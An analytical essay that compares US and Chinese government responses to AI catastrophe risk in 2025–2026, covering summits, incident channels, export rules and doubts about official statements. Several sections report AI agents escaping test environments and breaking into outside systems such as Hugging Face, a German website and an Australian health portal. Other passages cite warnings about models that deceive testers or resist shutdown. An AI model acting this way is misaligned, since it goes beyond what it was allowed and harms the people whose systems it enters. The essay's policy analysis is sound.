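In September 2026, Amodei, Altman and Musk called for a slower pace. Agreeing to it would have required a bigger sacrifice than any other signal available to either government. Both governments refused within days.

Trump responded to the warnings by comparing them to a "global warming scam", claiming that China would benefit from restrictions on AI, and writing "Whoever wins AI, wins!", according to ETV Bharat. Later that month, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News.

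Chinese state newspapers responded by attacking the Americans' motives. China Daily called the proposal a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook". Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The next day he was milder, saying that China took the risks seriously and that no country or company could solve them alone. He repeated Beijing's support for a leading role for the United Nations but did not offer to slow anything down.

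So each government told its public that a slowdown would serve the other country. Refusing to slow down is weak evidence that a government isn't worried, because a frightened government might still refuse if it expected its rival to keep going. Vance had given roughly that reason in 2025. China also had another reason, since a pause would have kept it in second place. In Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, who studies Chinese technology policy, argues that Beijing accepts that the risk is real but not that its own progress is the problem.

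Guo disputed the motives of the people warning about AI but accepted the danger, since he also asked governments to stop AI "getting out of control". Trump disputed the danger itself. A worried government could easily have given Guo's answer but would have been less likely to give Trump's. The answers differ only in words, though, and neither government gave anything up for its position. China has also not taken up Amodei's less demanding suggestion of placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

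### After the break-ins

In 2026, agents from American laboratories escaped from test environments and entered other organizations' systems. Kimi K3 also escaped from a test but did not try to enter other companies' websites.

A government would respond to such incidents even if it saw them as ordinary hacking, so only a response that requires a sacrifice is strong evidence that it fears catastrophe. The American response consisted mostly of requests, namely the voluntary White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force's call for companies to report incidents. The Federal Trade Commission's investigation of the laboratories has more legal force, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its agents' intrusion into Hugging Face, so that intrusion cannot have prompted it. The administration did not make any company stop training or withdraw a model over its agents' escape.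 In June, by contrast, it shut down two models over a reported jailbreak that had not led to any known attack.

Beijing also gave up little in its response, and the incidents it reacted to were mostly American. A CAC official warned about escaping models on 1 September, and the ministries put escape from test environments into their proposed export ban in October. In early November an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, said it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers. The May 2026 policy on agents can't count as a response because it came before the worst incidents, though it shows foresight about ordinary failures of agents. No Chinese regulator is publicly known to have delayed a Moonshot model after Kimi K3's escape, and Moonshot announced K3's successor about three months after releasing K3.

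Chinese regulations from 2025 require organizations to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, whereas no comprehensive federal rule requires American laboratories to disclose theirs, as Colville explains. Neither country's national rules guarantee that the public will hear about an incident, but American companies published detailed accounts in 2026. Chinese companies' technical papers describe agents misusing network access and crashing internal systems, but none describes an agent attacking an outsider. Perhaps no such attacks happened, or perhaps nobody published them.

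The Chinese state also controls what its companies can say about software flaws. Z.AI built a public list of flaws its model had found, then removed it and said future findings would go through state databases. Schaefer thinks a major security incident could turn Beijing against open-weight releases and that, judging by its handling of COVID-19, it would stop them before sharing what had happened. If she is right, China might make its biggest sacrifice for safety while outsiders struggle to explain it.

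The main cases compare as follows:

| Case | What it cost | Stated motive | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | | |
| H20 and H200 sales to China, 2025–26 | Part of the American lead in computing; earlier, Nvidia's sales | Keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology | None needed: officials did not claim a safety motive |
| Suspension of Fable and Mythos, June 2026 | 18 days of service, foreign trust, a conflict with the policy of exporting AI | National security; risk of diversion | Rivalry with foreign militaries, and a grudge against Anthropic |
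| Response to slowdown calls, Sept 2026 | Nothing | AI dangers are exaggerated; America must win | Fear that China would not slow down |
| Response to break-ins, summer and autumn 2026 | Little beyond officials' time | Responsible development | Need to be seen to act |
| Chip rule, 16 Nov 2026 | Chip sales, friction with Beijing and host countries | Close a loophole in existing controls | Rivalry, and the smuggling scandal |
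| **China** | | | |
| Support for open weights, 2026 | Nothing given up; accepts more misuse | Shared development and openness | Market share and influence abroad |
| Developers' limits on hacking ability, Aug–Nov 2026 | Some performance, borne by companies | Prevent misuse | Companies' reputations; the state's role is unproven |
| Response to slowdown calls, Sept 2026 | Nothing | Global governance through the UN | Unwillingness to stay behind the United States |
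| Response to break-ins, autumn 2026 | Little so far | Keep AI under control | Protection against American models |
| Draft export controls, 16 Oct 2026 | Some foreign business, much reduced by exemptions | Prevent misuse and keep AI under human control | Keeping valuable technology and data in China |

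## What do their agreements and refusals abroad show?

The AI texts that China and the United States have signed or proposed since 2023 constrain them very little. None of those below is legally binding or provides for inspections. Their value as evidence depends mostly on how specific they are about catastrophe and on what else a government stood to gain by signing or refusing.

| Date | Text or proposal | China | United States | How specific about catastrophe |
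|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Medium: "catastrophic" harm, problems of control |
| May 2024 | Seoul ministerial statement | Did not sign | Signed | High: weapons, AI that copies itself |
| Nov 2024 | Lima statement on nuclear weapons | Agreed | Agreed | High, but on one danger only |
| Feb 2025 | Paris summit statement | Signed | Refused | Low |
| July 2025 | World AI Cooperation Organization | Proposed it | Opposes global governance of AI | Low |
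| Feb 2026 | Members of the UN scientific panel on AI | Voted for | Voted against | Low: a general study of AI |

### Bletchley, Seoul and Lima

At Bletchley, China and the other signatories agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. China had not acknowledged this before in a text shared with Western governments, but it was easy to do so. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, launched two weeks earlier, had already asked for AI to stay under human control, and the declaration committed its signatories to little more than studying and discussing the risks.

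Six months later, ministers at the Seoul summit were more precise. Their statement covered models that help non-state groups make chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves. The United States signed, along with 26 other countries and the European Union. China took part in the summit but did not sign. This is the clearest case of Beijing declining to endorse a specific account of catastrophe, so Bletchley alone is incomplete evidence of Chinese concern. China may have objected more to the forum, which American allies ran, than to the content, since TC260 published a similar list of dangers under its own name less than four months later.

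Beijing was also slow to agree to bilateral talks with Washington. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in Biden's National Security Council, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese officials were unreceptive at first. They were unhappy about export controls, but changed their minds when they saw little downside to joining. Gewirtz worked for the side pushing for talks, so he may exaggerate its role. If he is right, the Chinese leadership in 2023 was not eager to discuss the danger with the only other country that could do much about it.

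The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* infers that Beijing saw the talks mostly as a way to steady relations, much as it had used climate talks, while Washington saw them as a way to manage risk. The choice of delegates is some evidence of what each government wanted, although China's science ministry and the CAC also took part in a supporting role. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the outcomes modest.

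The most concrete result came at a meeting in Lima in November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written before the 2026 dialogue began, describes this as the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. Both governments included it in their written accounts of the meeting, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on one side's account. But it was easy to agree to. Biden had given his own agencies a similar rule a month earlier, and hardly any leader would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war, so a government that wasn't worried about AI could have agreed almost as readily as one that was.

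### Paris, the United Nations and Shanghai

Some people treat the Paris summit of February 2025 as the point when the two countries swapped places. About 60 countries and organizations, including China, signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, while the United States refused to sign. At the same summit, Vance said he had not come to talk about safety, and China introduced CnAISDA.

But Britain also refused to sign, even though it had hosted the Bletchley summit. One of its reasons was that the statement contained too little about national security. The statement was mostly about access to AI, its effects on work and its energy use, so a government that was very worried about engineered pathogens could consistently have signed it or refused.

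Whether each government signed is weak evidence of how worried it is. Suppose that 95 per cent of worried governments in China's position would have signed, and 90 per cent of unworried ones. China's signature then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which raises a 50 per cent probability that its government is worried to 51 per cent. Suppose also that 70 per cent of worried American administrations with Trump's view of international bodies would have refused, and 85 per cent of unworried ones. The American refusal then has a ratio of about 0.82, which lowers a 50 per cent probability to 45 per cent. These figures are illustrative, but any similar guesses would leave the two governments only a few points apart.

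The two countries cooperated on AI at the United Nations before 2025. In March 2024 the General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which China co-sponsored. In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build up their AI capacity, with American support. Both excluded military uses, and neither had much to do with catastrophe. China's strongest statement at the UN came earlier, in the Security Council's first debate on AI in July 2023. Its ambassador, Zhang Jun, said the world should ensure that risks beyond human control did not occur and that people could press a "pause button" at critical moments, but he did not propose who should control it.

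In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to report each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, and a global dialogue where governments would discuss its findings. The Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026, with 117 countries, including China, in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. The American delegate objected that the UN had gone beyond its mandate. The panel can publish reports but can't regulate anybody, so the vote is slightly better evidence of American indifference than the refusal in Paris. A worried government might want more research on the risks, even from a body it disliked.

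The United States has also proposed cooperation at the UN. In September 2025 Trump told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the ban on biological weapons, with an AI system to check that countries were complying. The proposal was to use AI to enforce the ban, not to limit AI that might help someone make such weapons. Still, the effort would target one of the disasters that AI could make more likely.

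China made a more ambitious proposal in July 2025, when Premier Li Qiang used the World AI Conference in Shanghai to propose a World AI Cooperation Organization and offered the city as its headquarters. Li warned that AI might become exclusive to a few countries and companies, and presented the organization as a way for developing countries to share in the technology. The proposal also covered safety, but its main appeal was access. Beijing would benefit from hosting a new international body even if AI posed no danger, so the proposal is very weak evidence of worry.

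Two explanations unrelated to catastrophe account for much of this record. If China mainly wants to lead on global rules, it would favour texts from the UN or Beijing and be wary of groups run by American allies. It did so at the UN, in Shanghai and in Seoul, but it also signed at Bletchley and in Paris, where American allies hosted the summits. If the Trump administration mainly distrusts international bodies, it would refuse the UN panel but accept an arrangement with one other government that creates no institution. It did both in 2026. Worry about catastrophe explains the record no better. A worried China had more reason to sign in Seoul than in Paris, but China signed in Paris and not in Seoul.

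China's willingness to sign is therefore weak evidence that it worries about AI catastrophe, and the Trump administration's refusals are weak evidence that it doesn't. But distrust of international bodies doesn't explain why Trump cancelled the reporting requirement for American companies at home.

### The 2026 summits

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026. Each government described the meetings in its own way:

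| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A "protocol" to keep models away from non-state actors; possible work on guardrails | Constructive exchanges; agreement to start a government dialogue on AI |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange by November; a channel for "SI incidents" | A "China-U.S. AI Dialogue"; a channel for AI incidents |
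| Shenzhen, November | Humans involved in military decisions; minimal guardrails | More coordination against AI safety risks; AI always under human control |

The Beijing summit revived official talks after a gap of two years. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) notes that the second round of the Geneva dialogue never got onto the agenda after Trump took office. On 19 May, four days after Trump left Beijing, China's Foreign Ministry announced that the two leaders had agreed to launch a government dialogue on AI. The ministry named no topics beyond AI development and governance.

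Bessent told CNBC during the summit that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices, "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". The Chinese announcement mentions neither a protocol nor non-state actors. Beijing had a practical reason for leaving them out, because a serious protocol would have covered the open-weight models that Chinese companies publish and that Xi praised two months later.

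Another explanation is that Bessent was describing the danger that worried Washington most and Beijing least, terrorists using AI to make weapons. Sheehan told ChinaTalk that Chinese officials have been more sceptical of this danger than Americans, perhaps because they don't see their country as a likely target of foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagreed with that reason, since the Party plans obsessively for the worst case. He attributed the scepticism to Chinese assumptions about what AI adds to existing capabilities, and those assumptions may be changing.

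Sheehan said his impression, not based on inside information, was that the American side was pushing the topic in May. Gewirtz linked the change to Anthropic's Mythos, whose hacking abilities had alarmed the administration a month before. If they are right, the American government was the one asking for talks, both under Biden and under a president who had dismissed AI safety. Like the suspension of Anthropic's models in June, this suggests that it was worried about misuse. It is also a problem for the strong version of the symmetry argument, under which China should have been the one asking.

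After TC260 published the second edition of its Framework in September 2025, Sheehan also asked people involved what the new passages on safety reflected about policy. They told him that the issue was on the agenda but that they did not yet know what they thought about it. His account is second-hand and appears in no Chinese document, but it is plausible that the Chinese authorities put their fears in writing before deciding what to do about them.

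### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI on the weekend before Xi's September visit to Washington. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, citing Reuters, describes the talks as the first AI dialogue under Trump, with Bessent leading the American side. Bessent also runs the trade negotiations, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports the AI talks as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. The Americans had competitive aims as well as safety ones. According to a Reuters report in ThePrint, they worried that China might build a model as good at hacking as Mythos, and wanted to complain that Chinese companies were training models on the outputs of American ones.

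The White House announced the results on 25 September. According to its fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" and a channel for super intelligence incidents. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that both governments confirmed the channel and said they would speed up work on military crisis communications.

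The two governments did not agree on a name for the technology. The White House said both leaders would call it "super intelligence", but Beijing's statement called the new forum the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". According to Reuters, China said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. Chinese state media were still writing "artificial intelligence" in November. The disagreement is trivial, but it is a rare case in which outsiders can check an American account of what Xi accepted, and that account overstated his agreement.

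Each government also set limits. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Stan adds that the United States had asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI. Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). That description makes the dialogue sound as much like a development project as a safety measure.

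Neither government has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different triggers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, proposed an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and thought both leaders should be told quickly about anything involving nuclear command systems.

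The choice of trigger would affect which incidents count. The July break-in at Hugging Face, an American company, would count under Triolo's suggestion but probably not under Chan's. Two other incidents from 2026 might not count under either. OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it as a noticeboard for other agents, and Australia reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. Neither Germany nor Australia is a party to the channel, although a system that can break into an Australian portal can presumably break into a Chinese one.

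Triolo also told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system for making its companies report serious incidents. Neither has a complete one. No public Chinese rule requires a laboratory to report that a model tried to escape, and American federal officials could often pass on only what a company had chosen to tell them. Even if the channel worked, the two governments might therefore have nothing to send through it.

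The two governments gave up almost nothing by setting up the channel, and a government might want it for ordinary reasons, such as stopping a rogue agent's attack from being mistaken for an act of war. But a government that used it to report a serious incident would be telling its main rival that one of its laboratories had lost control of a system, and perhaps how capable that system was. An honest warning sent before the other side had noticed anything would therefore be much stronger evidence of worry than the agreement to have a channel.

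### What the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that both leaders had accepted that a human must take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that AI should not act autonomously in major military operations. If Xi did agree to this, he went well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

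The Chinese account does not confirm the military agreement. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), relaying the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi asked for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He had used nearly the same phrase in Shanghai in July, and the phrase does not mention weapons or armed forces. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, a Bloomberg report, adds that the Chinese readout promised greater cooperation on AI. No written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

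Bessent probably didn't invent the promise. Xi's general phrase covers military AI if taken literally, and the leaders may have said more in the room than Xinhua reported. But the Chinese side put its agreement on nuclear weapons in writing in Lima, and it didn't do the same for the broader promise in Shenzhen, although that would have been bigger news. Bessent's words are evidence of what the American government wanted to announce, but only weak evidence of what Xi accepted.

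The wording is also loose. Bessent spoke first of "any" military decision and then of "major" operations, which is a much narrower promise. Human involvement could also mean only approving a target list that a machine drew up. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces have sought to use AI to decide faster than their adversaries. He warned that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Nine months earlier, both governments had declined to join a non-binding declaration on military AI that 35 countries endorsed at a summit in Spain.

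Trump's descriptions of what he and Xi had agreed changed within two days. On 19 November he told NBC they agreed that at least minimal restrictions on AI would be good, but when asked what the minimum was, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 (2026), in *APEC｜特朗普：有與習主席討論AI 雙方一致認為設部份限制是好事*. Back at the White House he claimed that they had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together, according to the Russian state agency Sputnik. Yet in Shenzhen he had also warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports, and had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". A promise to write joint rules with no definitions, from a president who rejects international rules, is hardly evidence of worry about AI catastrophe. Xi's statements were more consistent, though he also promised less.

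There was even less public evidence of the dialogue that the White House had scheduled for November. Bessent had said in his New York speech that the Shenzhen meeting would advance it. By 28 November there was no public sign of a separate session, a list of participants or the exchange of testing methods that he had expected. The governments may have counted the leaders' meeting, at which Bessent and Secretary of State Rubio sat beside Trump, as the dialogue, or officials may have met quietly.

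Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If Beijing's own written account of that meeting includes the promise about military decisions, it will be much better evidence than Bessent's interview. If the two governments publish an agenda for their dialogue, outsiders will at least know which risks both are willing to discuss.

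## Are doubts about China applied to the United States by the same rule?

The agreements that China and the United States have signed are weak evidence about either government, so people with firm opinions on Chinese worry mostly rely on reasons for disbelieving Chinese officials. Six such doubts keep coming up. The consistency rule lets anyone use them, but a doubt that weakens a Chinese statement must also weaken any American statement it fits. The test is easier if each doubt is in words that could describe either government:

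| Doubt about China | The same doubt in neutral words | How well it fits Washington |
|---|---|---|
| *Anquan* means censorship | When officials say "safety", they mean something else that those in power want | Weakly on censorship, strongly on rivalry with China |
| The warnings are for foreigners | Officials express worry to impress an audience abroad | Weakly |
| Experts are worried, rulers are not | The worried people advise the government but don't run it | Strongly in 2026, except in Congress |
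| Development comes first | Growth and winning outrank safety | Equally |
| The rules on catastrophe do not bind | Nobody has to obey the official warnings | Equally since January 2025 |
| Officials care about content, not loss of control | Officials give their attention to a different problem | Equally, though the other problem is hacking |

### What officials mean by "safety"

In a 2025 article for China Media Project, Alex Colville made the best case that *anquan* means censorship. Besides the CAC's list of 31 risks, he cites sample test questions co-written by a body that helped draft the CAC standard. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and public art as a possible form of terrorism. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a Chinese safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to the standard, so Colville thinks they probably understood "safety"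 in the pledge in the same political way.

The controls can spread abroad. Yaqiu Wang's 2026 Jamestown Foundation article, *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights*, describes a Ugandan chatbot built on Alibaba's Qwen-3 model that repeated Beijing's preferred views of China and softened criticism of Uganda's own government.

A Chinese company cannot launch a public chatbot until it passes a political test. Trump also set a rule on political content, ordering agencies to buy only ideologically neutral language models, but it covers only government purchases. The doubt about censorship is therefore much weaker for the United States.

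American officials also use an ambiguous term, "national security", which covers both engineered pathogens and staying ahead of China. CAISI, the office that tests models for weapons knowledge, also published an evaluation that ranked DeepSeek's models below American ones. Anyone who assumes the political meaning of *anquan* when the context is unclear should, by the same rule, assume that "national security" means staying ahead of China.

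A defender of Beijing would reply that censorship explains vague texts but not specific ones, since a political censor has no reason to write about models that deceive their testers, as TC260 did. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of four experts' reports for the Asia Society on July's World AI Conference in Shanghai, Kristy Loke notes that Xi divided AI's risks into internal and external. She thinks this overlaps with the Western distinction between AI that its makers can't control and AI that people misuse. A defender of Washington would reply similarly, since the AI Action Plan names the weapons of concern. Both replies are good for the texts they cite, so the doubt is a reason to give little weight to the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable" but not to discount a text that describes the disaster.

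Colville also argues that AI which helps authoritarian governments manipulate information is itself a catastrophic risk. He may be right, and that would be a reason to fear the Chinese government, but it wouldn't be evidence of how worried that government is about AI catastrophe.

### Warnings for foreigners

Hannah Kelley, then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), asked whether China's support for AI standards was "all for show." Her reason, given in Webster's 2023 *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, was that China's conduct at home suggested very different priorities.

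Some of the best evidence for her doubt is in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a collection by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that fears superintelligence could kill everyone and hopes she is wrong. Its seven official items are Xi's Shanghai speech, his agreement with Biden on nuclear weapons, Ding Xuexiang's speech at Davos, Premier Li Qiang's in Shanghai, an ambassador's at the UN, the Foreign Ministry's governance proposals and the Bletchley Declaration. All seven were at least partly for foreigners. The collection leaves out the 2025 Politburo session and TC260's Framework, which would have been better evidence of official concern because their audience was mainly Chinese.

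Chinese scientists are easier to defend against this doubt. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay about three prominent researchers, draws mostly on Chinese-language sources, including many speeches to entirely Chinese audiences that nobody promoted abroad. Those speeches are unlikely to have been meant to fool foreigners. The essay acknowledges that some experts may talk about safety to join what it calls a global class of farsighted technologists. It also covers only scientists, so it can't show that officials are sincere.

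Kelley's question fits the Trump administration poorly, because it has usually wanted to sound unworried abroad, as Vance did in Paris. The exception is Bessent's line about keeping human judgment "in command", which he delivered to an American group devoted to relations with China. Trump's denials may also have been meant partly to reassure investors and voters. If Xi's foreign audience is a reason to discount his stated worry somewhat, Trump's domestic audience is a reason to discount his apparent lack of worry a little.

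An essay published by Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, suggests that countries now compete over how AI risk is defined. That would explain why each government's sharpest warnings in 2026 were often about the other country's models. State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned about Anthropic's Mythos, and Bessent warned about "dangerous" Chinese models. Such warnings show that officials think AI is powerful, but they are poor evidence that officials worry about the models built by companies in their own country.

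### Worried experts, unworried rulers

Bill Drexel, Kelley's colleague at CNAS, told the same interviewer that China's writers on AI safety seemed "somewhat peripheral". That was a reasonable description in 2023. But Singer and colleagues explain that academics are one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach China's leaders, and some of those worried about AI now have official work. Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed an "AI-45° Law", under which safety and capability should advance at the same rate, as a 45-degree line on a graph. Since March 2026 he has chaired TC260's working group on AI safety.

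Experts who worry about AI don't always ask leaders for much, either. Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He later said that the answer to a sharp spear was a stronger shield, not a blunter spear. A leader can easily accept that advice and still speed up development.

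If the same rule is applied to both countries, this doubt fits Washington better than Beijing in 2026. Many of the most worried Americans work for companies, universities and nonprofits, and the president called an AI takeover a hoax two months after Xi warned about loss of control. The removal of Collin Burns from CAISI is weaker evidence, because nobody has reported that his views on risk were the reason.

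Washington's defenders can fairly say that some worried Americans hold power, since senators vote on laws and committees call witnesses. China has no known equivalent. Beijing's defenders can reply that Xi, who outranks every senator, has given a warning himself. That is true of his general warning, but the detailed scenarios still come from people without authority. According to Triolo, there is little public evidence that Zhou's laboratory can demand companies' unreleased models or that its findings affect whether regulators approve them. The laboratory also builds its own models, so it would be judging its competitors.

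### Growth before safety

Singer and colleagues think Chinese leaders' immediate priority has been to promote AI for economic growth, though they have also signalled concern about safety. Regional leaders' incentives are clearer. Graylin reports that they are assessed on jobs, business growth and tax revenue, innovation, and social stability. An official in Hangzhou or Shenzhen who delayed a local company's model over a remote danger would probably do worse on the first three.

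The American version of the doubt is just as strong. The Action Plan is called "Winning the Race", and at the September summit Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times. But the doubt is not very informative about either country. Suppose that 90 per cent of worried governments would put growth first, and 97 per cent of unworried ones. Putting growth first then lowers a 50 per cent probability of worry only to 48 per cent. (The figures are illustrative.)

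In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (2023), an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, Drexel and Kelley argue that a country trying to catch up usually accepts more risk than the country in front, which would be a reason to treat the same priority as more dangerous in China. This is plausible, but a leader who is afraid of losing first place, as Trump seems to be, also has a reason to hurry.

Both sides also justify faster AI development on safety grounds. Bessent says American laboratories must keep their lead as a defence against Chinese models. People at Chinese laboratories told Graylin that if Washington cared about safety, it would allow them more chips, because companies short of computing power are more likely to cut corners on testing. Each argument suits the people making it, and an analyst who dismisses one as self-interested should dismiss the other.

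### Rules that nobody has to obey

TC260's warnings about catastrophe are guidance, and the binding measures are incomplete. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) found that China was extending its four-phase emergency system (prevent, warn, respond and recover) to advanced AI, but was still developing concrete mechanisms for prevention and warning. Those phases matter most if AI escapes human control, because people might then be unable to respond.

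At the end of 2024, this doubt applied much more to China than to the United States, because Biden had required American companies to report to the government. After Trump revoked that requirement, the doubt applied to both countries, and the voluntary White House accord in September did not change that.

California's AI law is binding, but it is limited evidence of Washington's concern because the state passed it and the Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws in general. The ban China proposed in October on exporting AI that hacks and copies itself is also limited evidence of Beijing's concern, because it is a draft and covers only exports.

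### Content instead of loss of control

The most recent version of this doubt comes from Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the Shanghai conference. Contacts close to China's regulators told him that in practice "safety" meant security and information control. He found that officials and companies paid little attention to weapons misuse, and that loss of control was largely absent from the companies' priorities. He advised American negotiators to propose cooperation against hackers and terrorists instead.

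Triolo came away from the same conference with a different impression. He called Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that they "could have been written by me". The two accounts are compatible if Graylin was describing what regulators enforced and Triolo was describing what leaders and researchers had begun to say. Graylin's advice is harder to reconcile with Matt Sheehan's impression that Chinese officials have been more sceptical than Americans about terrorists using AI. Both men rely on private conversations, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

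Graylin was also reporting in July, before a CAC official and TC260 warned in September about models that escape tests or resist shutdown. By November, there was therefore less reason to doubt that the Chinese government was paying attention to loss of control. The doubt about enforcement was still strong, because companies had to pass the political test and no public rule added loss of control to that test.

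The doubt as worded for China barely applies to the United States, because the American government pays little attention to the content of chatbots. Worded neutrally, it applies fully, because Executive Order 14409 covers only models that are unusually good at hacking. But a cyberattack could kill people, unlike a joke about Xi, so attention to hacking is better evidence of worry about misuse than attention to censorship is. On loss of control, the case for Beijing is stronger, because no federal document since January 2025 describes the danger as fully as TC260 does.

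### Does openness make American evidence more reliable?

The United States has a free press, independent courts, an opposition in Congress, companies that publish accounts of their accidents, and some legal protection for whistleblowers. These help outsiders learn what happened, but they justify giving an American statement of concern about AI more weight than a Chinese one only if they make the American government less likely to issue such a statement when it isn't worried.

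A free press makes it risky for a government that isn't worried about AI to make false claims that reporters can check. If the Commerce Department said it had tested 40 models when it had tested none, somebody would probably leak the truth. But a reporter can't do much to disprove a claim to take AI safety seriously. The press is therefore a reason to trust American accounts of testing more than Chinese ones, but not a reason to trust American expressions of concern more.

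Courts matter less. They make binding laws more credible, but they also protect companies from officials who want to restrict them, and they can't show whether a president means what he says.

Congress is the most important difference between the two countries. Nobody tells senators to sound worried, so their worry should count for more than an individual Chinese official's. But until Congress passes legislation, it is evidence only about those senators.

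Kelley said that whistleblowers in China had "essentially no protections", and recalled that the authorities had harassed and detained doctors who raised the alarm about COVID-19. This makes the absence of public complaints from Chinese AI companies almost meaningless. An absence of complaints from American companies would mean more, but American employees have complained.

The American incident reports are useful, but they show more about companies than about the government. Loke notes that Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed July's break-in by OpenAI's agents. The government did not require that disclosure, so it deserves little credit for it.

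Openness also gives outsiders more evidence of American indifference. They know about Trump's "hoax" remark and the order he declined to sign in May. If a Politburo member had been as dismissive in a closed meeting, foreigners probably wouldn't know. Openness should therefore make outsiders more certain of how worried the American government is, without raising their estimate.

### The argument that authoritarian states hide accidents

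Drexel and Kelley have a broader argument about secrecy, which starts from the Chernobyl nuclear disaster of 1986. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Chinese officials risk their careers by reporting bad news, so they suppress early signs of trouble.
2. The state censors accidents after they happen, so the public never learns to fear new technology or to demand safer practices.
3. Companies and officials who face little pressure take more risks, and small failures grow into large ones.
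4. AI can produce very large failures, so the danger of AI accidents is greatest in China.

They support the first two steps with a long record. China hid the SARS outbreak for about four months, starting in 2002, and the disease infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. The government then spent $850 million on public health measures meant to prevent another cover-up. Even so, it did not acknowledge that COVID-19 spread between people until 20 January 2020, by which time seven million people had left Wuhan. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans.

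CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), which Drexel wrote with Caleb Withers, reaches the same conclusion. It finds an "outsized likelihood" that AI catastrophes will start in China, citing the Party's push to accelerate AI, its record of handling crises and its censorship of accidents.

This is a good argument about where a disaster might happen, but it is much less useful for judging how worried a government is. After SARS, the Chinese government was worried enough about epidemics to spend $850 million to prevent another cover-up, yet officials hid the next epidemic. Chinese leaders might likewise sincerely fear losing control of AI and still run a system in which a frightened laboratory director tells nobody that a model has escaped.

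Secrecy could also make Chinese leaders worry less by keeping near misses from them. But they can read about American ones, and TC260's examples suggest that Chinese regulators have been learning from accidents that their own system might have concealed.

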